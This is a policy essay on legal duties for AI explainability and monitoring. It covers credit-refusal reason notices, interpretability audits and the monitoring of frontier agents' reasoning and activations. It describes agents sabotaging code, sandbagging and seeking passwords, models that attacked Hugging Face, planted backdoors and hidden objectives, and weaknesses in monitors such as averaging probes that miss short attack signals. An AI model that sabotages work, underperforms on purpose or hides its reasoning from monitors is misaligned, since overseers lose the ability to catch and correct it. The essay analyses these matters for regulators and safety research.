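The measured flip rate was 73.2%. The two most common statements attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1% of the total) and to a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). These statements contradict each other, so a regulator who received both in filings could not treat them as differences in emphasis.

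| What Mahale held fixed or left out | Pairs of analysts who disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Everyone uses the same scoring metric | 59.4% |
| The statement leaves out the circuit's size | 57.3% |
| Only circuits of equal size compared | 27.5% |
| Equal size, and the statement leaves size out | 27.1% |

Agreeing on one setting would therefore not solve the problem. The scoring metric made more difference than any other single choice, yet disagreement remained close to 60% after Mahale held it constant. Comparing circuits of equal size reduced disagreement far more, but size is a result of the analysis, so a regulator could not simply tell analysts to use the same size.

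The analysts' circuits also differed in substance, with the median pair sharing only 4% of their connections. When Mahale tested which sentences each circuit got right, pairs of circuits matched on about 60% of them, barely more than chance. This counts against the most natural defence of the method, that analysts find different parts of the network that do the same job.

The method does pick up something about the model, since real circuits disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for randomly drawn circuits of the same size. But the study covers only one task in a model that is tiny by current standards. Mahale had registered a plan to repeat it on a second small model but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. One of the four scoring metrics supplied 52% of the surviving explanations, because most explanations scored with the other three failed.

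The categories can also be criticized because a refused loan applicant has no interest in whether the early or the late layers produced the decision. Mahale anticipated this by providing a separate set of statements for the person affected, which begin with the part of the input that mattered. Even in the crudest version, which allowed only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random choice.

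### Why an audit needs two auditors to agree

Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only because a second auditor would reach the same conclusion. Without that agreement, a company could run many defensible analyses and file the most flattering one. If the bank's model appeared to rely on an applicant's postcode under some analysis settings and on her income under others, the bank could report income without lying. Psychologists had the same problem when they found that researchers who could choose their analysis freely could make almost any result look statistically significant.

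Disagreement would also weaken enforcement. If a regulator fined the bank based on one analysis, it would have to defend that analysis in court against the bank's expert, who could present a different but equally respectable one. Even a company that wanted to comply would struggle to learn from its own reports, because if this year's explanation differed from last year's, its engineers could not easily tell whether the model or the analyst had changed.

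Auditors who all kept the software's default settings would agree far more often, but they could all be wrong. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a finding holds when the settings change, which Mahale's proposed standard measures. The company would list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each. It would then run the analysis with all of them and report how often the most common finding came up. A regulator who tolerated 5% disagreement would require that finding to account for at least 95% of the results. The most common finding for GPT-2 accounted for 41.1%, so it would fail even if the regulator tolerated 20% disagreement.

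Under this standard, the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But the company would draw up the list and could keep it short, so an auditor would need the power to add to it. Cost is another obstacle, because running thousands of analyses is far more expensive on a frontier model than on GPT-2. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive checks become prohibitively expensive at frontier scale.

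Readers of an audit report can also miss weak evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, varying only the evidence supplied with each passage. Some reports drew on notes about the text, and others on readings from inside a second model. Reports based on the internal readings cited more items (an average of 10.1, versus 3.9), but reviewers rated their claims as less firmly grounded in the passage (3.25 out of 5, versus 4.52).

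Yoo then supplied internal evidence that belonged to a different passage, and the model cited it almost as often. In 39 of those 60 reports, the reviewers found the conclusions largely correct but the use of evidence seriously wrong. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. A small AI model wrote the reports, and the passage contained the answers, so a human inspector looking for sabotage might do better. The experiment still gives regulators reason to be wary of counting how much internal evidence a report contains.

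### What agreed standards would change

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study, in 2025, found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Peer review had not caught the conflict, and a regulator who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

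A June 2026 proposal describes a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that never become papers. Specialists would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. A tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

Suppose the coding agent's developer claims to have found and removed the circuit that made the agent sabotage code. An auditor today has no agreed list of checks for such a claim. Under guidelines like those in the proposal, the auditor would ask at least four questions:

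- Does the method also "find" a sabotage circuit in a network with random weights, where none exists?
- Does the explanation hold on examples that the developer did not use to find it?
- Did the developer report the cases in which the method failed?
- Does switching the circuit off stop the sabotage?

If researchers later discredited an assumption behind the claim, the tracking system would alert everyone who relied on it, including the auditor. Much of this knowledge is now in forum posts, which the auditor would find only by chance.

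Other fields have built standards of this kind. Biologists agreed on the minimum that a report of a gene-activity experiment must contain, and medical researchers grade the certainty of clinical evidence. Lan and colleagues answer the complaint that standards would stifle a young field by proposing equally modest guidelines for interpretability, covering only what any sound experiment needs. They also say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice. Their platform was still a proposal, so a legislature could not simply refer to its guidelines in a statute.

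### Can interpretability find faults anyway?

Inspectors can sometimes find a fault in a model without being able to explain how the model works. For example, an inspector who learns that a coding agent reacts to a secret trigger can stop its release without knowing which layers cause the reaction.

In a 2025 Anthropic test, a "red team" planted a hidden faulty objective in a model, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. Teams with access to the model's internals found the objective, but a team limited to black-box access did not. In his 2025 essay, Amodei reported that several teams had succeeded and that some of them had used interpretability tools productively.

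The result is good evidence for white-box access but weaker evidence for interpretability itself. Access to a model's internals also lets a team do other things, such as retrain the model to see how it responds, and Amodei credits interpretability tools in only some of the successful investigations. The single black-box team may also have failed through bad luck or lack of skill. Above all, the teams knew there was something to find. An auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know this, and would have to decide when to stop looking and how many false alarms to accept.

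The answer to the objection would be stronger if researchers used interpretability to discover, before a commercial model's release, a fault that nobody had planted. The nearest example in the survey by Orgad and colleagues is Anthropic's analysis of Claude's internal activations during a safety audit in 2025. They place it among the field's precise and well-tested uses but do not say that it exposed a particular fault. They also describe research that used knowledge of models' internal representations to remove backdoors, the kind of hidden trigger an inspector would look for in the coding agent.

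Orgad and colleagues admit that such successes are a small part of the literature. They partly blame incentives, because journals and conferences accept new methods without asking whether anyone can use them. Researchers also tend to study small models and tasks that end after one predicted word, like Mahale's, while the coding agent writes thousands of words and acts on them. When researchers compared methods for steering a model's behaviour, ordinary prompting and further training often beat interpretability. The comparison concerned control rather than inspection, but it gives lawmakers a reason to seek evidence of interpretability's value over simpler methods before they favour it.

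### Which laws the objection defeats

Even if its methods are crude, a company under a disclosure duty can report which ones it used, what it found and what it failed to find. The report could still mislead if the company published one explanation and left out others that contradicted it. Mahale's results suggest addressing this by requiring the company to report how many defensible settings it tried, even if it tried only one, and how far the results agreed.

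Whether a company can meet a result duty depends largely on the result required. If the coding agent's developer must catch a set share of planted sabotage, testers can count the catches whether the developer uses probes, logs or a method not yet invented. A law could instead require the developer to prove that its model contains no dangerous mechanism. Orgad and colleagues call that kind of verification largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public, so no company could honestly certify that its model complied.

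Other ways of testing frontier models are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, threshold definitions or institutions that would assess companies, and that most of what the plan needed to work did not yet exist. A company that supports such a plan accepts that a law can be passed before the methods it depends on are finished. It would need to explain why interpretability should have to be more mature than the tests it prefers.

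The objection is strongest against a law that names a method, but how strong depends on the method. It defeats a requirement to file a circuit-level explanation, because the explanation would depend on the analyst's settings. It is weaker against probes, because a regulator could supply a fixed set of prompts and count how many dangerous ones a probe missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. Two auditors who ran the same probe on the same prompts should get the same count. Google DeepMind's work informed probes that already run in Gemini, so it is reasonably clear what a law could require.

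Requiring probes by law could still be unwise. Lan and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. A sabotage probe for the coding agent might learn to recognise discussion of security flaws, and then flag honest repairs and miss sabotage that involves no such discussion. They recommend following a probe with an experiment that changes the activations to see whether the behaviour also changes. The regulator's count would also depend on the quality of its prompts, and examples of real deception by a frontier model are hard to collect. These are reasons to test a probe carefully before requiring it, but they no longer support Amodei's claim that lawmakers would not know what to require.

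### Would a mandate improve the methods or freeze them?

Supporters of a mandate can reply that interpretability stays immature partly because nobody has to use it. If the law required companies to examine their models, they would hire more researchers, buy tools and quickly discover which ones failed on real products. The incentives that Orgad and colleagues describe support this reply, since researchers currently gain little from proving that a method works in practice. Amodei's account of a race between interpretability and the growing power of models also supports it. He wanted Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on the field, but in 2025 he could only encourage them. If the methods take until the 2030s to mature and dangerous models arrive first, waiting would mean deploying those models without them.

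The counter-reply is that a mandate would make companies spend money on compliance, which may not improve their understanding of their models. Amodei's June 2026 essay draws on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety framework. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to consume 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A company can rewrite its own framework when this happens, but changing a statute is much harder. If a 2026 law had named today's circuit-discovery software, a developer might still have to file that software's output years after researchers had switched to other methods.

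The money could even make the methods worse. Mahale cites earlier research on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two common measures of how good an explanation is. The researchers found they could raise both scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. Companies that had to reach a legal minimum on such a measure would have a reason to try the same, and engineers who might have improved the science would work on raising the score instead.

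A law that requires a particular interpretability method risks locking it in after it becomes obsolete. The risk is greatest when the method is written into a statute, because a regulator's guidance is easier to revise. Under the FRONTIER Act's licensing rule, an inspector could lose its licence for relying on obsolete methods, and the EU Code's commitment to state-of-the-art evaluation works similarly. Each of these arrangements needs officials who can tell when a method has become obsolete, and agreed standards for interpretability evidence would help them most with that judgement.

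A legal duty to achieve a result, such as catching planted sabotage, could also create demand for better methods without naming any. If probes or circuit analysis caught attempts that log reviews missed, companies would have a commercial reason to pay for them. Companies would drop methods that added nothing, and the public would lose little. However, developers would improve at finding the kinds of sabotage that testers know how to plant, and a fault that arose by itself in training might look quite different.

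## What happened where explanations were already compulsory?

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the duty still applied when some of them replaced simple scorecards with neural networks. Their experience counts against the claim that nobody can explain a complex model on demand, at least where the model scores one person on a limited number of facts. But lenders choose how to calculate the reasons, and two defensible methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

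Newer explanation requirements in Europe, American health care and South Korea show what happens when companies cite trade secrets or technical difficulty, or when a government loses interest in the rules.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Since Congress amended it in 1976, lenders that refuse an application, close an account or worsen its terms have had to give the customer a statement of specific reasons or explain how to get one. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the "principal reason(s)", and a lender can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

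Congress required lenders to explain their decisions so that they would have less room to discriminate and so that applicants could improve their finances or correct mistakes in their files.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice must mention it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

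The bank with the loan-screening model could therefore comply by sending a letter that lists "level of debt" and "length of credit history", but it would still need a sound way to find those reasons.

### From a score to a reason

Staff at the bank Wells Fargo published one way to find the reasons for a credit refusal. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, then divides the difference between their scores among the factors the model uses.

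This is easy if the model simply adds up its factors. The contribution of factor *k* is

*Eₖ* = *bₖ*(*xₖ*ᴰ − *xₖ*ᴬ),

where *bₖ* is the factor's weight, *xₖ*ᴰ is its value for the declined applicant and *xₖ*ᴬ is its value for the approved one. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. The method, called Baseline Shapley, therefore starts from the reference applicant's values and switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. The contributions always add up to the whole difference.

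Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers. Their neural network used ten facts to predict whether a customer would default within 18 months, and it refused anyone whose predicted risk exceeded 25%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. The gap was about 3.24 in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. After merging the facts that measured nearly the same thing, they divided this gap as follows:

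| Factor | Contribution | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% |
| Balances owed | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| Heavy use of available credit | 0.018 | 0.5% |
| Late payments | 0 | 0% |

The notice would give two reasons: the length of the applicant's credit history and the number of recent inquiries. A lender could produce it without anyone understanding what the network's individual neurons do.

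The duty also affects which models lenders build. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model should never treat an applicant as safer because she has missed more payments, since no lender could sensibly explain such a decision. They built this constraint into their network and compared it with an unconstrained one. On new data, the constrained network ranked a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter about 79.7% of the time, compared with about 78.7% for the unconstrained one. Explainability did not reduce accuracy in this test, though the test used one simulated dataset and the margin was small.

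The credit record shows that lenders can operate under a duty to explain their decisions, but not how often the duty made them give up a more accurate model. If lenders avoid models whose decisions they can't explain, the models in use will all look explainable. Amodei's remark that the law already keeps opaque models out of mortgage assessment is consistent with lenders avoiding such models.

### Where the reasons mislead

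The choice of reference applicant can change which factor ranks first. Suppose a simple model adds 0.2 to an applicant's log-odds of default for each year of credit history she lacks and 0.5 for each recent inquiry. She has two years of history and five inquiries. Compared with a barely approved applicant who has three years and one inquiry, her history contributes 0.2 and her inquiries 2.0, so inquiries rank first. Compared with a very strong applicant who has 15 years and no inquiries, her history contributes 2.6 and her inquiries 2.5, so history ranks first.

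The CFPB's commentary accepts a comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score, a comparison with all applicants, or any method that gives substantially similar results to either. The case for the first is strong, since the applicant wants to know why she did not qualify. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) make this argument in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and point out that the Wells Fargo method permits this comparison. The published example instead used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

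Factors that act together cause a subtler problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, because whichever switches first adds nothing and the second adds 4. A notice with two reasons therefore names late payments and inquiries, although correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors.

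The total in this example is 9.5 above the reference. If the bank's cut-off were 6 above it, correcting a mistaken entry about credit use would bring the applicant down to 5.5 and get her the loan. If she corrected the late payments instead, she would be at 6.5 and the bank would still refuse her. The notice would give her no reason to check the credit use entry. A notice with four reasons would list all four factors, so the danger of missing such a mistake is greatest when a lender names only a few reasons or the model uses many factors.

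Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not always help either. A penalty might apply when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules leave open how a lender should treat joint effects.

Overlapping facts can also push a different reason down the list. In the Wells Fargo example, a second refused applicant had three entries about late payments, which accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, while credit history accounted for 26%. The two largest reasons would both have concerned late payments. After Nair and colleagues merged the three entries, credit history came second.

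All these problems can arise at an honest lender, but a dishonest one could also design its model to deceive the explanation tool, because such tools often work by feeding the model artificial applicants. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt models of this kind, including one that secretly based loan approvals on gender, and tested two widely used explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, in ten experiments. In nine, the tools named the feature the model really used as the most important in no more than 5% of explanations. Rawal and colleagues are promoting their own method, which did far better, but the weakness they exploited was already known. Baseline Shapley also relies on scores for artificial applicants, each a mixture of two others, so a similar trick might work against it. An examiner who read only the letters would not notice this kind of deception.

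### Is complexity an excuse?

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) rejected the argument that a model could be too complex to explain. Lenders had the same duty to give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they used. A lender that could not give those reasons could not use the model, and its failure to understand its own methods was "not a cognizable defense". The circular added that explanation methods applied after a decision only approximate the model. Lenders had to be able to check the approximation, which might be impossible for the least interpretable models.

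The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the sample forms lenders use for these notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The agency withdrew nearly 70 documents that day. Mondaq's *CFPB withdraws dozens of guidance documents as part of deregulatory push* lists three general reasons: to reduce compliance burdens, avoid overlap with other agencies and remove guidance that went beyond the law.

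The withdrawal did not repeal the duty, because the circular only interpreted an existing statute and regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the notice requirement remains, and the commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe what the lender scored. Neither contains an exception for complex models, so a lender that used complexity as a defense would have to persuade a court that an exception is implied. But the lender would no longer face an official statement that the argument fails, and the CFPB, having withdrawn that statement, may be less eager to bring the case. The National Consumer Law Center, which publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers, refers readers of its copy of *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) to its own paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

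### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have a different concern about the same models, which is that a bad one can lose a bank money. From 2011, guidance known as SR 11-7 set out how banks should test and control their models. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, reported that some banks feared an earlier official request for information would lead to rules that went further and stifled models which "defy easy explainability".

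Supervisors have since relaxed their approach. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

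The voluntary guidance advises banks to have independent experts challenge a model and to check, usually before its first use, whether its design is sound. For some models, it suggests that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind them. A bank that buys a model should try to understand its design and performance, even if the supplier withholds the code.

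The new guidance would cover a large bank's loan-screening model but not the coding agent, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Supervisors with 15 years of experience in model oversight thus chose not to extend it yet to the type of model that now causes most concern. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the OCC, which supervises national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of these systems. It also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

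### What Europeans may learn about a credit score

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people were entitled to a potentially more useful explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she could not afford it. EU data-protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency that had run the check, objected that further detail would reveal trade secrets.

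The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the person how much different data about her would have changed the result.

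In the example of the short credit history, the applicant would learn from such an explanation that correcting her credit use would have been enough for approval. The American notice omitted this. The explanation would not reveal the network's weights. The bank would still have to decide which changes to mention, since many might lead to approval.

The data-protection authority or a court, not the company, decides in each case whether trade secrets outweigh the person's right, and the company must give it the disputed material. Under the judgment, a member state cannot settle the question in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access that would expose a trade secret. The case concerned a person's request about her own data, whereas an inspector's request for a whole model raises wider questions of secrecy.

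### Two tests of political durability

A rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services completed in December 2023 required vendors of federally certified health-records systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supplied, starting at the beginning of 2025. The rule did not require disclosure about each decision a tool made. A hospital with a tool that estimated patients' risk of sepsis could look up its intended use, its training data and the tests of its accuracy and fairness.

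In December 2025, the department proposed to remove it as part of a broader cut in certification requirements. The proposal does not change the rule until the department finalizes it, but vendors had complied for less than a year when their regulator announced that it no longer wanted the information. A company deciding how much to invest in such disclosures would take that into account.

In the United States, the duties that agencies created or interpreted on their own have been easier to weaken than the one Congress wrote. The CFPB withdrew its circular after three years, and the banking agencies softened their guidance after 15, while the credit statute's requirement that lenders give reasons has lasted half a century. These are only a few cases, and the credit duty may also have survived because lenders found it cheap to meet. Still, they suggest that a disclosure duty for frontier developers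 would be harder to weaken if it were set by statute, with the technical detail left to an agency.

South Korea put its duty to explain in a statute but weakened it from the start. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers "high-impact" uses, including loan screening. Companies must prepare to explain a system's result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train it, but only as far as is technically feasible. The American rule has no such limit. Under the CFPB's 2022 reading, a bank that could not explain its model had to stop using it. In South Korea, a bank might argue that it owed applicants a less complete explanation because its model was harder to explain, which would reward it for choosing a more opaque model.

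The effect of the duty depends largely on who decides what is feasible, and by what standard. The excuse would be narrow if officials compared the bank with others that explained similar models, but the duty would have little effect if they accepted the bank's own account of its model.

The penalties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A company that neglects the explanation duty would normally first be ordered to correct the problem, and could be fined only if it ignored the order. The law's first year therefore can't show whether the threat of a fine makes companies provide explanations.

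### How far this applies to general-purpose models

The calculation behind a credit notice does not scale to the coding agent. Baseline Shapley runs the model on every combination of the two applicants' factors, so ten factors require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs. Nair and colleagues consider about 20 factors manageable, which means roughly a million runs. If each word counted as a factor, a 1,000-word instruction would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, far more than any computer could complete.

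Other tools save time by testing only a sample of combinations. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra runs to explain one answer and LIME needs 5,000, according to Rawal and colleagues. They tested such tools on a small language model that predicted the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. On ordinary hardware, SHAP took an average of 22 minutes per explanation. The passages it highlighted matched those human readers had marked as important much better than random highlighting did. But this measures agreement with the readers, and the model might have relied on different passages. The model also gave only one of two answers, while the coding agent produces thousands of words and takes a long series of actions.

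The agent's actions also have no obvious baseline for comparison. A refused borrower can compare herself with an approved one, but when the agent changes a line of code, an investigator could compare that with leaving the line alone, a different change or a different instruction. Each comparison would produce a different list of reasons.

Even an accurate explanation of one action would answer a narrower question than the one regulators ask about frontier models. A borrower wants to know why the bank refused her loan, while an inspector of the coding agent wants to know whether it might sabotage a future training run under conditions that no test has yet produced. Good explanations of the agent's harmless edits would not answer the inspector's question, however many there were.

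The legal design is easier to transfer than the mathematics. Under Regulation B, regulators have never prescribed a single method, and they did not wait for specialists to agree on one. They made the lender responsible for giving accurate reasons and let it choose a model and a method that could supply them. A duty to catch planted sabotage would treat a frontier developer the same way, so the developer could no longer use its model's complexity as an excuse. But lawmakers would have to be stricter about which methods they accept, because a misleading credit notice may deprive one applicant of a loan, whereas a misleading report on the agent could let a dangerous model keep running.

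## Should the law require companies to monitor a model's reasoning?

A law should require frontier developers to monitor their agents, but it should specify how much misconduct the monitoring must catch and let developers choose the technique. A rule requiring companies to read the chain of thought could soon accomplish little. Reading it already reveals less about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than about the company's previous model. Since August 2026, OpenAI has itself asked for a legal duty to monitor.

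### From a suspicious score to a paused run

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company expanded after its models attacked Hugging Face. Suppose such a system is monitoring the coding agent as it repairs a program, and the agent starts looking for an employee's password. Probes score the agent's activations at every word fragment it produces. A suspicious score sends the run to an automated investigator, which examines the agent's actions, any reasoning it can read and the preceding steps. More powerful and expensive investigators take over as concern grows.

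OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detects a concern. A law could instead require a monitor to approve each risky action before the agent takes it, but that would also slow down legitimate work.

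When the probes that Kramár and colleagues built at Google DeepMind work with a second model, the system compares the probe's score *s* with two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂:

- If *s* ≤ *τ*₁, it lets the prompt through.
- If *τ*₁ < *s* < *τ*₂, it asks a language model to decide.
- If *s* ≥ *τ*₂, it treats the prompt as an attack.

In one test, the language model had to judge only 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

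Probes can miss a short signal in a long text. Suppose 10 words in a 1,000-word request describe an attack and score 5 each, while the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages the scores would classify the request as harmless. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and one of their remedies uses the highest score instead of the average. The coding agent's records could run to many thousands of words, so its developer would face the same problem.

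Written reasoning is most useful for detecting misconduct that looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. If a coding agent wrote a weak safety test, its actions alone would not show whether it had done its best. Deleting a database, by contrast, would be conspicuous even if the agent had written no reasoning.

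### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs and the developer's agents complete ten million runs a year. Nearly all of them are harmless, so the number of false alarms is about

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000.

If a person spent half an hour on each review, the work would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs for a year. A frontier developer could afford that. But if the agents completed the ten million runs in a single week, the developer would need 125 reviewers working 40 hours each.

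Real cases of sabotage would be hard to spot among the false alarms. If 100 of the runs contained sabotage and the monitor caught 90, fewer than one alert in 100 would be real, and reviewers who have dismissed dozens of false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one too. If an automated second check removed 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, about 500 false alarms and 85 real ones would remain. Roughly one alert in seven would then be real, but the check would have discarded four or five cases of sabotage.

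A law requiring companies to review alerts would have to specify whether software may do the first review. If a person had to review every alert, a company could save money by making its monitor less sensitive.

The law would also have to specify whether the error rate is measured per step or per run. If the monitor checks each of 100 steps in a run and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of harmless runs would trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. That is about 950,000 of every 10 million harmless runs. Two companies could therefore both report an error rate of 0.1% but have very different numbers of false alarms to review.

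### What monitoring costs

Kramár and colleagues note that checking everything with a second model as capable as the first could double running costs. Probes make monitoring much cheaper because they can settle most cases without a second model.

| System | What it checks | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, probe alone | Users' prompts | Less than 1/10,000 of the cost of a language-model monitor |
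| Google DeepMind, probe plus language model | Users' prompts | About 1/50 of the cost of a language-model monitor |
| OpenAI, probes plus automated investigators | Activations, actions and available reasoning | About 20% of the computing power used by the runs it monitors |

The gap is large partly because the systems do different jobs. Google DeepMind's probes screen for users seeking help with cyberattacks, while OpenAI's system monitors agents during long tasks for misconduct that nobody requested. The Google figures show that activation monitoring can be cheap in a commercial product, but catching sabotage by an agent may cost far more. Kramár and colleagues also cite two studies that found Anthropic's probes cost-effective for detecting misuse.

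OpenAI estimates that a developer spending $50 million on running agents would spend about $10 million more on monitoring them, though it says the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

### The industry's voluntary norms

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers adopt common tests of monitorability, publish the scores in model cards where appropriate, and consider monitorability when choosing algorithms, training data and model designs. For example, a developer might reject a change that made its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum prefers designs that force a model to write out long reasoning, at least until interpretability offers as much insight. It says other considerations may override these norms, so a company could depart from them without breaking a promise.

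The Forum does not recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought. It wants developers not to train a model to make its reasoning "look nice", because such training can make the reasoning a less truthful record. A company that published everything would be under pressure to remove embarrassing passages, and the easiest way might be to train the model not to write them. Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since rivals can use a model's reasoning to train their own models.

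This argument against publicity is sound, but it doesn't justify withholding the text from a regulator that keeps it confidential. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice already agree to give chains of thought to outside evaluators. A regulator could still create the same pressure if it fined companies for what the reasoning contained. It should instead penalise companies for failing to monitor or for ignoring an alert, not for having a model that writes down a bad plan.

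A company can also accidentally break the norm against grading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had scored text that included the chain of thought during some training of recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside researcher mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A law requiring companies to keep graders away from the chain of thought would need a way to detect such mistakes and a lighter penalty for companies that report their own.

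### The monitorability tax

Keeping a model's reasoning readable can cost money even if nobody reads it. This cost, called the monitorability tax, is separate from the 20% that OpenAI spends on monitoring, and it could be much larger.

Most language models use a design called a transformer. To reason at length, a standard transformer has to write words and read them back. A "looped" transformer runs the output of one group of layers through those layers several times before it writes anything, so part of its reasoning leaves no text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. At that rate, a developer that kept the standard design would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance.

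OpenAI used looping in part of Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's saving may therefore be well below those figures. Some of the experts Kahn quotes were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications.

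*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes keeping models' reasoning readable as a coordination problem. Suppose two rivals would both prefer that every developer kept its models' reasoning readable. If one switches to a looped design and halves its computing costs, it can charge less, and the other has to follow or lose customers. Both may end up with models they can't monitor well, although neither wanted that. A voluntary norm does little to prevent this once the saving is large.

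### How a regulator could check

Delaney and colleagues consider three ways to coordinate: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The choice depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society. A voluntary agreement might survive a small tax, but a large one would give each company a strong reason to leave. A domestic law could bind every developer in the country, though foreign rivals could still switch.

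Under a voluntary agreement, a regulator could compare the scores that companies publish if they all used the same tests. OpenAI has released data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report results, although some of the tests rely on private data. An outside evaluator with access to the raw reasoning could repeat the public tests, but would also need to confirm that the company had tested the version it was selling.

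Under a domestic law, the regulator could demand more. It could inspect the model's design for loops, check the training code for graders that score the chain of thought, and measure what the model can do when it is not allowed to write any reasoning. If a model can finish long tasks this way, a chain-of-thought monitor has little to read, whatever the model's design. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in OpenAI's system card, suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

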